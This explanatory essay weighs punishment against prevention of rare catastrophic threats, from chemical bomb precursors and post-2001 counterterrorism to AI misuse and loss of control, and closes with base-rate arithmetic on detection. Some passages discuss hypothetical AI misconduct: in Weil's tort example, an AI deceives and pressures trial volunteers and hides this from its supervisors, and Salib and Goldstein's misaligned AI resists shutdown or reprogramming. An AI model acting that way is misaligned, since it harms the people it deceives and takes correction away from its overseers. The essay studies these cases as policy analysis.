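# Costs and failure modes of shifting institutions from punishment to prevention of rare threats

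## Punishing harm and preventing it

A preventive regime is a set of rules, agencies and tools meant to stop harm before it occurs by watching, screening, restricting or intervening early. A punitive regime is a set of rules and agencies that respond to harm or wrongdoing after it happens, and deter it through the threat of that response. Most countries have both, but since the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, governments have moved staff, money and legal powers towards prevention, especially of rare and very severe harms. They have also enlisted banks, airlines and software companies to help.

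Institutions that shift from punishing harm to preventing it treat some harmless people as threats (false positives). Their powers also tend to spread beyond their originally stated purposes (mission creep). It is hard to tell how much harm they avert, because nobody can observe an attack that did not happen. Governments and companies that want to prevent catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problems.

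### One buyer, five responses

Some chemicals used in farming or hairdressing can also be used to make a bomb, but nearly everyone who buys them is a farmer or a hairdresser.

Punishment is a penalty the state imposes on someone for an offence they have committed. If someone buys chemicals and sets off a bomb, a court sends the buyer to prison. Deterrence is the effect that the threat of a penalty has on people's choices, as when the buyer thinks about prison and leaves the chemicals in the garage. Deterrence can work without the buyer ever being punished, but only if the buyer knows about the threat, thinks the penalty is likely and wants to avoid it. It therefore works less well on suicide bombers, who have little fear of prison.

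Incapacitation takes away a person's ability to do harm, whatever that person wants. It is easy to confuse with punishment because prison does both. A judge who wants to punish the buyer bases the sentence on what the buyer did, while one who wants to incapacitate the buyer considers what the buyer might do next and may impose a longer sentence because of it.

Prevention covers any step that directly stops the harmful act, such as a shop refusing the sale, a police officer visiting the buyer, or a manufacturer diluting the product until it is useless for bombs. Incapacitation is one kind of prevention. Precaution means acting against a possible harm while the evidence is still too thin to say how likely it is, or whether it exists. Limiting sales of a product that chemists know can make a bomb is prevention, while banning a product that nobody has shown can make one, because a bomb would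 be so terrible, is precaution. Some cases fall between the two, such as a police officer acting on a weak tip about one buyer.

### When the state should step in

The economist Steven Shavell gives the standard account of when each response makes sense. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) sorts methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when the enforcer steps in and who the enforcer is. His later book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), develops the scheme and separates three points at which the state can step in. It can act before a dangerous act takes place, as when it fences off a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can step in after a dangerous act, whether or not the act caused harm, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers even if there has been no fire, or punishes a gunman who missed. Or it can wait for harm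 and then impose a sanction, as in accident law.

For the chemicals, intervening at those moments would mean refusing the sale, prosecuting someone who has built a bomb, and prosecuting someone who has set one off. Shavell concedes that his model is simplified, because it has only one act. A real plot is a series of acts (buying, mixing, planting, detonating), so authorities who step in "before the act" are nearly always responding to an earlier act, and often to a legal one.

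He measures success as the benefit people get from what they do, minus the harm they cause and the cost of enforcement. It therefore counts as a loss when a hairdresser cannot get supplies.

His first condition is information. If the state knows less than the people involved about how dangerous an act is, it does better to wait, because harm is evidence of danger. For example, a state that cannot tell which gun owners will threaten somebody may do best to allow people to carry guns and punish those who brandish them. If the state knows more than the people involved, it does better to act beforehand. Users of an insecticide who do not know that it causes cancer will not be deterred by penalties for causing cancer, so the state may prefer to ban the insecticide or, more cheaply, tell them about the risk.

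The next condition is whether sanctions bite. They do not if offenders are hard to catch, or if they cannot pay. Shavell gives some arithmetic. Suppose an act is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so society is better off without the act. If the state waits for the harm and then makes the person pay, the person stands to lose, on average, a tenth of whatever the state can take:

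0.10 × assets ≥ 50, so assets ≥ 500.

Suppose someone gains 50 from an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100. Because people can't pay more than they own, a penalty imposed only if the harm occurs deters only those who own at least 500. A certain fine of 100 for the act itself deters anyone who owns at least 50. The gap grows as the harm gets rarer and bigger. If the harm is 10,000 and its probability is 1 percent, the expected harm is still 100 and the fine still deters someone who owns 50, but the penalty for harm deters only those who own at least 5,000.

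A fire in a theatre or an accident at a nuclear power plant can do far more damage than the owner could ever pay for. Shavell thinks this is a large part of why governments regulate theatres and nuclear plants in advance. Governments also punish attempted crimes because the harm they risk is severe enough that the expected harm is high, even when an attempt causes none.

A state that waits for harm also spends less on running the system, because most dangerous behaviour hurts nobody and there are few cases to handle. Shavell guesses that if courts handled all the carelessness that might cause an accident, they would have at least a thousand times as many cases as they get from actual accidents. Some preventive measures, such as fences, are still cheap. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) had earlier used much the same factors to compare lawsuits with safety rules: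 who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer would ever face a suit, and what administration costs.

In the bomb case, some of these conditions favour stepping in early, because the bomber may be dead afterwards, could never pay for the deaths, and may not care about prison. Another condition favours waiting, because the buyer knows what the chemicals are for, and the shop assistant and the police mostly do not. Both arguments are strong when a rare and catastrophic threat comes from an unknown person, and theory can't resolve the conflict between them.

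Shavell's discussion of safety rules suggests a way to manage this problem. Regulators tend to set rules for things they can judge with confidence and check easily, such as sprinklers, and not for how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. For chemicals, the equivalent would be a limit on strength or quantity for every customer, instead of a shop assistant's guess about each customer's character. Shavell calls much of this discussion conjectural, and his weighing of benefits and harms does not separately count fairness to the person the state stops.

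### Preventive justice

The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner have studied fairness to that person. According to the University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project* page, they ran a three-year study, ending in 2013, of the coercive measures states take in the name of crime prevention and public protection. Their 2014 book *Preventive Justice* covers police stop-and-search, detention before trial, indefinite detention of "dangerous" offenders, counterterrorism powers, quarantine and immigration controls, among other things. In each case, the state acts against people before they have done harm, in case they do. Philosophers and lawyers had written at length about what justifies punishment, but much less about what justifies these preventive measures, except in relation to terrorism.

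Ashworth and Zedner find prevention in the writings of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, in the founding of Britain's first police force and in the welfare state. Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive justice*, considers this history one of their book's main contributions. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought preventive justice "preferable in all respects to punishing justice". Another *Book review* (2015) points to old examples in English criminal law. Courts have long had the power of "binding over", which they use when they expect someone to breach the peace. Offences of possession, and "inchoate" offences such as attempt, also let the state act before anyone is hurt. On this view, prevention is old but has intensified in recent decades.

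Their worry is about safeguards, and a clear example is what UKRI's *Preventive Justice*, the public funder's record of the project, describes as a hybrid or "two-step" measure. Ashworth explained how it works in *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner* (Tzannetaki and Billis, 2020). The police ask a civil court, or a criminal court applying civil rules, for an order against someone who may be a danger to others. If the court agrees, it sets conditions, such as keeping 200 metres away from any children's playground. Breaking a condition without a reasonable excuse is then a crime, even if the person meant no harm, and in many cases the maximum sentence is five years in prison. Ashworth said English law had about twenty-five preventive orders, very few of which require a criminal court.

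Suppose the chemical buyer were under an order of this kind that banned them from buying fertiliser. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the buyer bought fertiliser, which is legal for everybody else, and would never have to prove a bomb plot to a criminal court.

Some orders cover a public space instead of naming a person. Zedner described one to Tzannetaki and Billis that the authorities may announce with nothing more than small notices stuck to lampposts. Anyone who does something the order forbids, such as lying down or swearing, is liable to an on-the-spot fine of £50. Someone who does not pay can be taken to court and fined up to £1,000, and failure to pay that fine can lead to prison. Zedner and Ashworth call the general problem "under-criminalisation". They argue that if a measure hurts like a punishment, the person subject to it should get the protections of a criminal trial.

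Ashworth also told the interviewers that the evidence behind incapacitation is "really not very strong". He condemned Imprisonment for Public Protection, an English sentence that kept many offenders in prison far longer than their crimes deserved.

Zedner admits that if prevention is brought back inside the criminal law, the demands of security may weaken the law's protections for everyone. Carvalho objects that the book uses the principles of punishment to fix the problems with prevention without properly asking whether those principles contribute to them. This is a fair criticism of the book as political philosophy, but it does less to weaken the practical complaint, since a person can lose the right to a criminal trial even if criminal trials are flawed.

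### The turn after September 2001

In the United States the change of priorities was explicit. On 8 November 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft wrote to the heads of the Department of Justice's branches in *Prevention of Acts Threatening Public Safety and National Security* (2001): "We must prevent first and prosecute second." He told them to share information about threats more widely, analyse it better and coordinate with other agencies. The USA Patriot Act, which Congress had just passed, let them share material from wiretaps and grand juries that the law had previously restricted more tightly. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported on 9 November that even gathering evidence for prosecutions would become a lower priority.

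Prosecution continued, but part of its purpose changed. In a speech of the same date (Department of Justice, 2001), Ashcroft described a campaign to arrest and detain lawbreakers, with the single objective of getting terrorists off the street before they could strike. The campaign used ordinary criminal law for incapacitation. The Department of Justice's *Strategic Plan 2001* kept investigation and prosecution as two of its three lines of defence against terrorism but made prevention the highest priority. Some officials went further with the "one percent doctrine", under which a one percent chance of catastrophe called for the same response as a certainty.

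The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had the most to change, since its agents were used to building cases about past crimes. Attorney General John Ashcroft revised its guidelines in May 2002, saying that investigators also had to be free to collect information about crimes that somebody might be about to commit (Kozaryn, 2002, *Ashcroft Revises FBI Guidelines to Counter Terrorism*). According to *Shifting from Prosecution to Prevention* (Department of Justice, 2002), a fact sheet from the same week, the FBI now had ten ranked priorities, with terrorist attacks first, cyberattacks third and violent crime eighth. It planned to raise its counterterrorism force from 2,178 to more than 3,700, counting its partners in joint task forces, and to take 400 agents off drug investigations. It set up a group to review financial records and planned a new cyber division. It also asked the public for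 help through a telephone line, which took more than 180,000 calls in under two months and produced nearly 30,000 leads, and a website, which brought in another 225,000 tips.

It is less clear how deep the change went. Five years later, officials described it to PBS as a new duty to stop crimes from happening, and some at the FBI had come to see prosecution as beside the point. TRAC, a research group that analyses federal enforcement records, examined the Justice Department's case data and concluded that the FBI had made some progress but did not appear to have achieved its new priorities. Case data are an awkward test of this change because they show what agents brought to court and omit anything agents prevented without a prosecution.

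The European Union, which has no equivalent of the FBI, turned to prevention largely through legislation. The legal scholar Valsamis Mitsilegas, in Verfassungsblog's *The European Union and Preventive (In)Justice* (2022), describes three shifts: from investigating acts to acting on suspicion, from targeted action to general surveillance, and from a focus on the past to a focus on the future. Criminal law expanded in steps, each covering conduct further removed from an actual attack. A 2002 law introduced a broad definition of terrorism, a 2008 law made it a crime to provoke terrorism publicly, and a 2017 law covered travel by would-be foreign fighters and help with that travel.

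Mitsilegas sees the same blurring of criminal and other law that troubles Ashworth and Zedner. His example is the listing of suspected terrorists for sanctions. The EU's top court insisted on fair procedure for people on the lists, but it declined to decide whether such severe and lengthy sanctions amount to criminal penalties. Classifying them that way would have called for stronger safeguards. In other cases, the court has blocked preventive measures. It annulled a law that made communications companies retain customer data and struck down an agreement to send passenger data to Canada.

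### Three regimes and two threats from AI

Counterterrorism screening sorts people, mostly travellers, by how dangerous officials think they are. Airlines pass on booking details, and officials or software check them against government watchlists of known or suspected terrorists, and sometimes against travel patterns that analysts find suspicious. A match can lead to a search, an interview or denied boarding. If the shop had reported the chemical buyer, the report might have surfaced in screening, among other places.

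In financial surveillance, private firms do much of the monitoring. Banks check who their customers are, monitor payments, freeze the money of people on sanctions lists and send the government suspicious activity reports about transactions that might involve crime. Governments built this system to fight money laundering and later extended it to the financing of terrorism. A bank would see the buyer's payment to the chemical supplier, but probably not what the supplier shipped.

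Cyber defence software scans files, logins and traffic for signs of attack and blocks or isolates whatever looks hostile, often without human involvement, while engineers repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Punishment works poorly here, for the reasons Shavell's theory would predict. The Department of Justice noted in its 2001 plan that hacking tools were easy to get, attacks crossed borders, and many countries lacked the laws, investigators or will to pursue attackers. A single flaw can also expose many organisations at once because they run the same commercial software.

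Catastrophic AI misuse is people's deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or comparably severe damage, such as getting an AI model to help with a biological weapon. There is still a human offender to deter or punish, but as with the bomber, the offender may be impossible to find or may not care about being punished. The company that runs the model is in roughly the same position as the chemical shop. It can refuse a request, but it usually knows little about who is asking or why.

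Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. It could happen without anyone intending harm, so there may be no criminal to deter. A court could still hold the developer liable, as it could the owner of a nuclear power plant, but the damage might far exceed what the company could pay, and a penalty would not restore people's ability to switch the system off.

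## The argument for acting before the harm

Shavell's conditions help to show when early intervention is efficient. Restricting people who have not harmed anybody needs a fuller justification. For rare catastrophes, the strongest one has five premises:

1. Some harms are so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards.
2. The threat of punishment does not deter everyone who might cause such a harm.
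3. Preparations for it produce signs that the authorities can detect in time.
4. Acting on those signs reduces the expected harm by more than it costs.
5. No less restrictive measure would work as well.

The state should act before the harm if all five premises are true, but it may have no good reason to if even one is false. For example, when someone buys chemicals that can be used to make a bomb, the bomb might be catastrophic, the buyer may not fear prison, the shop has a record of the sale, and a police visit costs little. But if diluting the product would make it useless for bombs, the police don't need to visit customers.

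### Harms nobody could pay for

Shavell argued for regulating nuclear power plants in advance because an accident could cost more than the owner could pay. The same argument applies to AI developers. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, there might not even be a working court in which to sue the developer.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that lawsuits can still do most of the work. (Tort law is the law under which people sue those who injure them.) His idea is to make a developer pay for the catastrophe it risked on an occasion when its AI did a smaller amount of damage, which it can afford. In his example, a company has an AI system run a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer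 harm worth $100,000, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

It therefore awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A company that expects such awards has a reason to make its systems safer, or to wait, and no official has to decide in advance what the company may build.

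Such an award would be difficult to get under current American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they resist awards many times larger than the harm (this one is 200 times larger). Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. Nobody knows how to estimate the 0.2 percent well, but he points out that regulators have to guess the same number before they have seen the system fail.

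A bigger difficulty is that a dangerous system may not fail in a small way first. If only one risky release in ten leads to a lawsuit of this kind, the company expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court could multiply the award by ten to correct for this, but many companies do not have $20 billion. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if these small failures, or "warning shots", are unlikely, or if the precautions that prevent small accidents do little to prevent huge ones. He would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get an affordable policy nor raise enough money to insure itself could not release the model. As Weil admits, this is partly regulation, with insurers taking on the role of licensing officials.

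### People and machines that punishment does not deter

Liability at least deters companies, which want to stay in business. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, whether out of hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

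People who want to cause mass destruction have so far lacked the means. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaida both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have banned nuclear physics, but students would have guessed why, and nobody can remove all the glass and metal from a country. He thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city. Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, but a later invention might not be. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody knows whether the urn contains one.

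Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technological development, if it continues, will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including some apocalyptic ones. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

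In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also distinguish actors who can be deterred by threats from those who cannot. They propose deterring rival states by threatening to sabotage those states' most dangerous AI projects. Terrorists are harder to predict, so the strategy for them is to limit what they can do.

Threats may also fail against AI systems, for a different reason. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, consider a highly capable AI that is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with those of humans. People will want to turn it off or reprogram it. Either would stop it from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and its likely resistance gives people more reason to turn it off quickly. Each side does best by attacking, although both would be better off if neither did. Threatening to shut the AI down if it harms someone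 adds no deterrence, because the AI already expects people to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein argue that such an AI could become possible to deter if it had the right to make contracts, own property and bring basic tort claims, because it could then gain from trading with people and would have something to lose. Fines could then deter it much as they deter corporations. They argue that a right not to be shut down would not work, partly because people could not credibly promise to respect it. One worry is that property would help a misaligned AI become more powerful. They reply that trade can benefit both sides even when AI is better than people at every task, since the AI's time may be too valuable to spend on the less valuable ones. This shows that trade can be better than no dealings at all, but the proposal is least convincing for an AI strong enough to seize what it wanted at little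 risk, because that AI would compare trade with theft.

### Signs that arrive in time

If the threat of punishment does not deter someone, the state has to find and physically stop them. Bostrom says that finding them depends on how long their preparations take, how visible these are, and whether the authorities can tell them apart from behaviour nobody wants to ban. Buying chemicals for an attack, for example, is visible but looks just like a farmer's purchase.

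Bostrom's most extreme answer is a thought experiment, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world economic output.

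Without such a system, frightened governments might lock people up on weak evidence, for instance whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 percent chance that someone will try to destroy a city. Bostrom predicts that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. What people would accept then is little guide to what they should accept now, when no cities have been destroyed. How much suspicion should justify locking someone up depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how rare real plotters are.

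The objection to surveillance is that it might be as dangerous as the threats it is meant to prevent. Bostrom himself says that such powers could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that repression may create the people it is supposed to catch. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes opposing totalitarianism to reduce the number of such people, and mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones.

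A character in a novel is weak evidence, though the mechanism is plausible. Bostrom's paper also provides a basis for a reply. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would require one such person or thousands. By the same reasoning, a surveillance state that doubled the residual would raise the risk by a similarly modest amount, though it could still do enormous harm in other ways.

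Bostrom argues against waiting because a surveillance system takes years to build, whereas someone could publish an easy recipe for mass destruction tomorrow and leave governments only days or hours to respond. He suggests building the system early and not using it fully until it is needed. This changes the argument from acting on signs of a plot to watching everyone, or preparing to, before there is any sign. In the terms used for the chemical shop, that is precaution rather than prevention. Bostrom accepts that a system on standby would make oppression more likely, and he does not say whether it would be worth that risk.

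### When acting costs less than waiting

In November 2001, according to a review by Jeremy Waldron in the London Review of Books, Vice President Dick Cheney learned that Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission in Kandahar. The meeting took place a month before the September 11 attacks. Cheney's advisers began to speculate about the chance that the scientist was offering to help al-Qaida get a nuclear device. Cheney concluded that if there was even a 1 percent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty", a position that became known as the one percent doctrine.

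A 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack justifies a lot of effort to prevent it. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. But suppose the only way to prevent it is a war that would kill 5,000 people. If officials treat the attack as certain, the war seems to save a net 95,000 lives. At the real probability, the war would kill 4,000 more people than it saves, on average.

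The reasoning no longer takes probability into account, and how much this matters depends on how drastic the response is. Hardly anyone would object to questioning a scientist, whether the chance of a threat is 1 percent or 50 percent. Preble (2021), in *The consequences of a US overreaction to the perceived threat of terrorism*, describes how the doctrine spread from that one nuclear case to a range of terrorist threats, on the assumption that overreacting would have only minor consequences. He estimates that, twenty years later, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and other counterterrorism campaigns had cost well over $6 trillion. About 801,000 people had died, including more than 387,000 civilians.

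One doctrine did not cause all of that, and some of those campaigns had other motives. Preble also notes that bathtub drownings and collisions with deer have been a far greater risk to Americans since 2001 than Islamist terrorists. This comparison is weaker evidence than his figures for the wars, because twenty years without a nuclear attack are little evidence about a danger that might occur once in a century. But the assumption that overreaction does little harm was clearly wrong.

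A rule that ignores probability also makes it impossible to rank threats. In June 2026, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported the judgments of 272 experts on 24 areas of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the areas at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continue. The one percent doctrine would require an all-out response to all 18 at once. According to the researchers' announcement, *New paper*, catastrophic outcomes include more than $100 billion in financial losses as well as more than a million deaths.

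According to Cayman Compass' *Going Cheney on climate* (2009), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that Vice President Cheney seemed to be endorsing the precautionary principle, which environmentalists such as Al Gore applied to climate change. But Bertram (2008) observed in *The one per cent doctrine* that Cheney's rule covered military and terrorist catastrophes, while the US government had not treated climate change as a certainty.

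In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) had already explained why the principle gives no guidance in its strong form, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who creates a possible risk and calls for regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids them all. People think it gives guidance because they look at one danger at a time. They notice the dangers that come easily to mind, think about how bad an outcome would be but forget how unlikely it is, and overlook the side effects of the remedy. City Journal's review of Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* gives his example of a long war to prevent another 11 September, which might inflame people and produce more terrorists.

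This is a strong objection to the one percent doctrine, but not to taking unlikely disasters seriously. Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money on reducing a small chance of disaster, as in counterterrorism. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, he defends precautions against the worst cases because people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians tend to delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits are far off. He also distinguishes risk, where officials can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot.

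Sunstein returned to the subject in *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* (2016), arguing that people who fear attack and people who fear surveillance each take precautions against their own worst case and ignore the other's. He would weigh costs and benefits where possible. Where they are too hard to estimate, he suggests simpler aids, such as asking how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to justify it, avoiding needless burdens, and banning illicit purposes such as punishing free speech. He would also give priority to eliminating the worst outcomes, but that rule gives little guidance if the two sides disagree about whether the worst outcome is a nuclear attack or a police state.

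### Whether anything milder would do

Even a preventive regime that does more good than harm is hard to justify if something less restrictive would do as much good. Hendrycks and his co-authors think nothing less restrictive would be enough for AI. Against terrorists, they propose nonproliferation, modeled on efforts to keep enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons out of the wrong hands. Governments would track advanced AI chips. Companies would protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and from employees who want to publish them. They would also build safeguards into their models to detect and refuse malicious requests.

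Hendrycks and colleagues argue against the alternative of letting the technology spread and relying on defenders to use it as well as attackers do, because they think the attacker has the advantage where it matters most. An engineered virus copies itself while researchers are still working on a vaccine. Defenders of power and water systems have to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. These systems often run old software that sometimes goes years without an update because operators cannot easily shut them down.

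The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take the other side in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whoever causes it. They are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify "extraordinary" government action, and they give three marks of such action:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate, and not because of harm that has already happened.
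- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. Nonproliferation always has two of them, because it restricts AI developers for what somebody else might do in the future. It may also bypass the normal process, depending on how the government enacts it.

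Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation is brittle as well as burdensome. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck because the core techniques are well known. They estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to control downloadable models, then access to models that companies run themselves, and perhaps what researchers may publish. One breakthrough that made models cheap to train could undo these controls.

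Attempts to prevent harm have been too restrictive before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

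Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is computer security. When self-spreading programs began causing billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, distributed fixes faster and paid people to report flaws. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match have been free to download for years and are now standard equipment for defenders. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps.

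Two things weaken this case. First, screening DNA orders is really prevention rather than resilience. It applies to laboratories' customers instead of AI companies, and it will treat some harmless customers as suspects. Second, the history of computer security involves harms that people recovered from. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline while defenders were catching up. Society can learn from a mistake of that size, but learning from a virus that killed millions of people in the meantime would be far harder.

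They also say that governments neglect resilience because it needs money, legislation and cooperation among many organisations, while restricting a few companies needs only the executive branch. This is a reason to improve government, as they say, but it also gives the other side some support, since a milder measure is no substitute for a harsher one if only the harsher one would be carried out.

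Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to Hendrycks and his co-authors and explains more precisely why restrictions would become less effective over time. Building the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, but once a model can do a particular thing, such as help a novice make a dangerous virus, the cost of building another that can do the same falls quickly. She says a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive even as they became less effective.

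Toner instead proposes preparing during the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a leading company's model acquires a dangerous ability and when anyone can have it. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment and expand monitoring for new diseases. She favours limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the open release of powerful models. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The dispute is therefore more about how long restrictions can last, and what people do in the meantime, than about whether to restrict dangerous AI.

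The argument for acting before the harm depends largely on speed. If hospitals and water companies need ten years to replace their software and the buffer lasts only one, they will adapt too late, although an indefinite restriction might not hold either. Toner thinks our chances are poor if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have often adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience of machines more capable than people, and she is much less hopeful that adapting along the way would prevent loss of control.

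Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might give AI developers a reason to reduce the chance of catastrophe. Their study for the research organisation RAND, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds. The three rounds took place in January and February 2025.

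The panel was not enthusiastic about most of the measures, and by the end it was more sceptical that most were feasible. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The panel thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on steps that do not depend on the federal government, such as legal protection for researchers who look for dangers.

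This gives limited support to people who prefer milder measures. The panel was small and entirely American, and it answered almost two years ago. The experts also judged both feasibility and desirability, so a strict rule can score badly because Congress will not pass it, even if it would work better than a voluntary one.

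## Why most alarms are false when the threat is rare

People preparing a catastrophe may leave signs, but harmless people, who are far more numerous, leave similar ones. When the threat is rare enough, even a very accurate detector mostly flags people who have done nothing wrong.

### What an alarm is worth

How much an alarm means depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of real threats in the population. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people that it flags. Together they give the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are real threats. To find it, divide the number of real threats the detector flags by the number of people it flags altogether. With base rate b, sensitivity s and false positive rate f:

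PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company has one billion users, and 100 of them are plotting mass murder. Its detector flags 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It therefore catches 99 plotters, but 0.1 percent of the other 999,999,900 users is about a million people:

PPV = 99 / (99 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0001

Only about one flagged user in 10,000 is a plotter, even though the detector classifies 99.9 percent of all users correctly. People often overlook this because they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the threat is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

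Better sensitivity would hardly help, since a perfect detector would catch only one more plotter. For half the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the false positive rate by a factor of 10,000, to about one in ten million. A flag is still useful, because a flagged user is about a thousand times more likely to be a plotter than a random user, whose chance is one in ten million.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for signs of an attack. He imagined a small organisation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines produce a million log entries a day. He assumed two attacks a day, each leaving traces in ten entries, so two of the day's 100,000 groups of ten entries come from attacks. If the software raises a false alarm for one harmless group in 1,000, staff get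 about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. If it raises one for only one harmless group in 100,000 and catches every attack, about two thirds of alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of attacks, 58 percent of alarms are still real. Axelsson concluded that such software is limited by how well it avoids false alarms, not by how well it recognises attacks.

Axelsson then looked at published tests of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to his target, but in the most ambitious test, detection rates fell sharply for new attacks. He says his assumptions about how often attacks happen are subjective. They are also generous compared with the search for plotters, because attacks in his imaginary organisation are 200 times more common than plotters among the billion users.

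### Adding a second review

The company would not normally act on a million flags without looking at them again. Suppose a second review keeps 95 percent of the real plotters and only 1 percent of the harmless users:

| | Plotters | Harmless users | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the detector | 99 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| After the second review | 94 | 10,000 | 1 in 107 |

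This is a large improvement, although the company has now missed six plotters instead of one. A third review as good as the second would leave about 89 plotters and 100 harmless users, which is close to a list the police could use.

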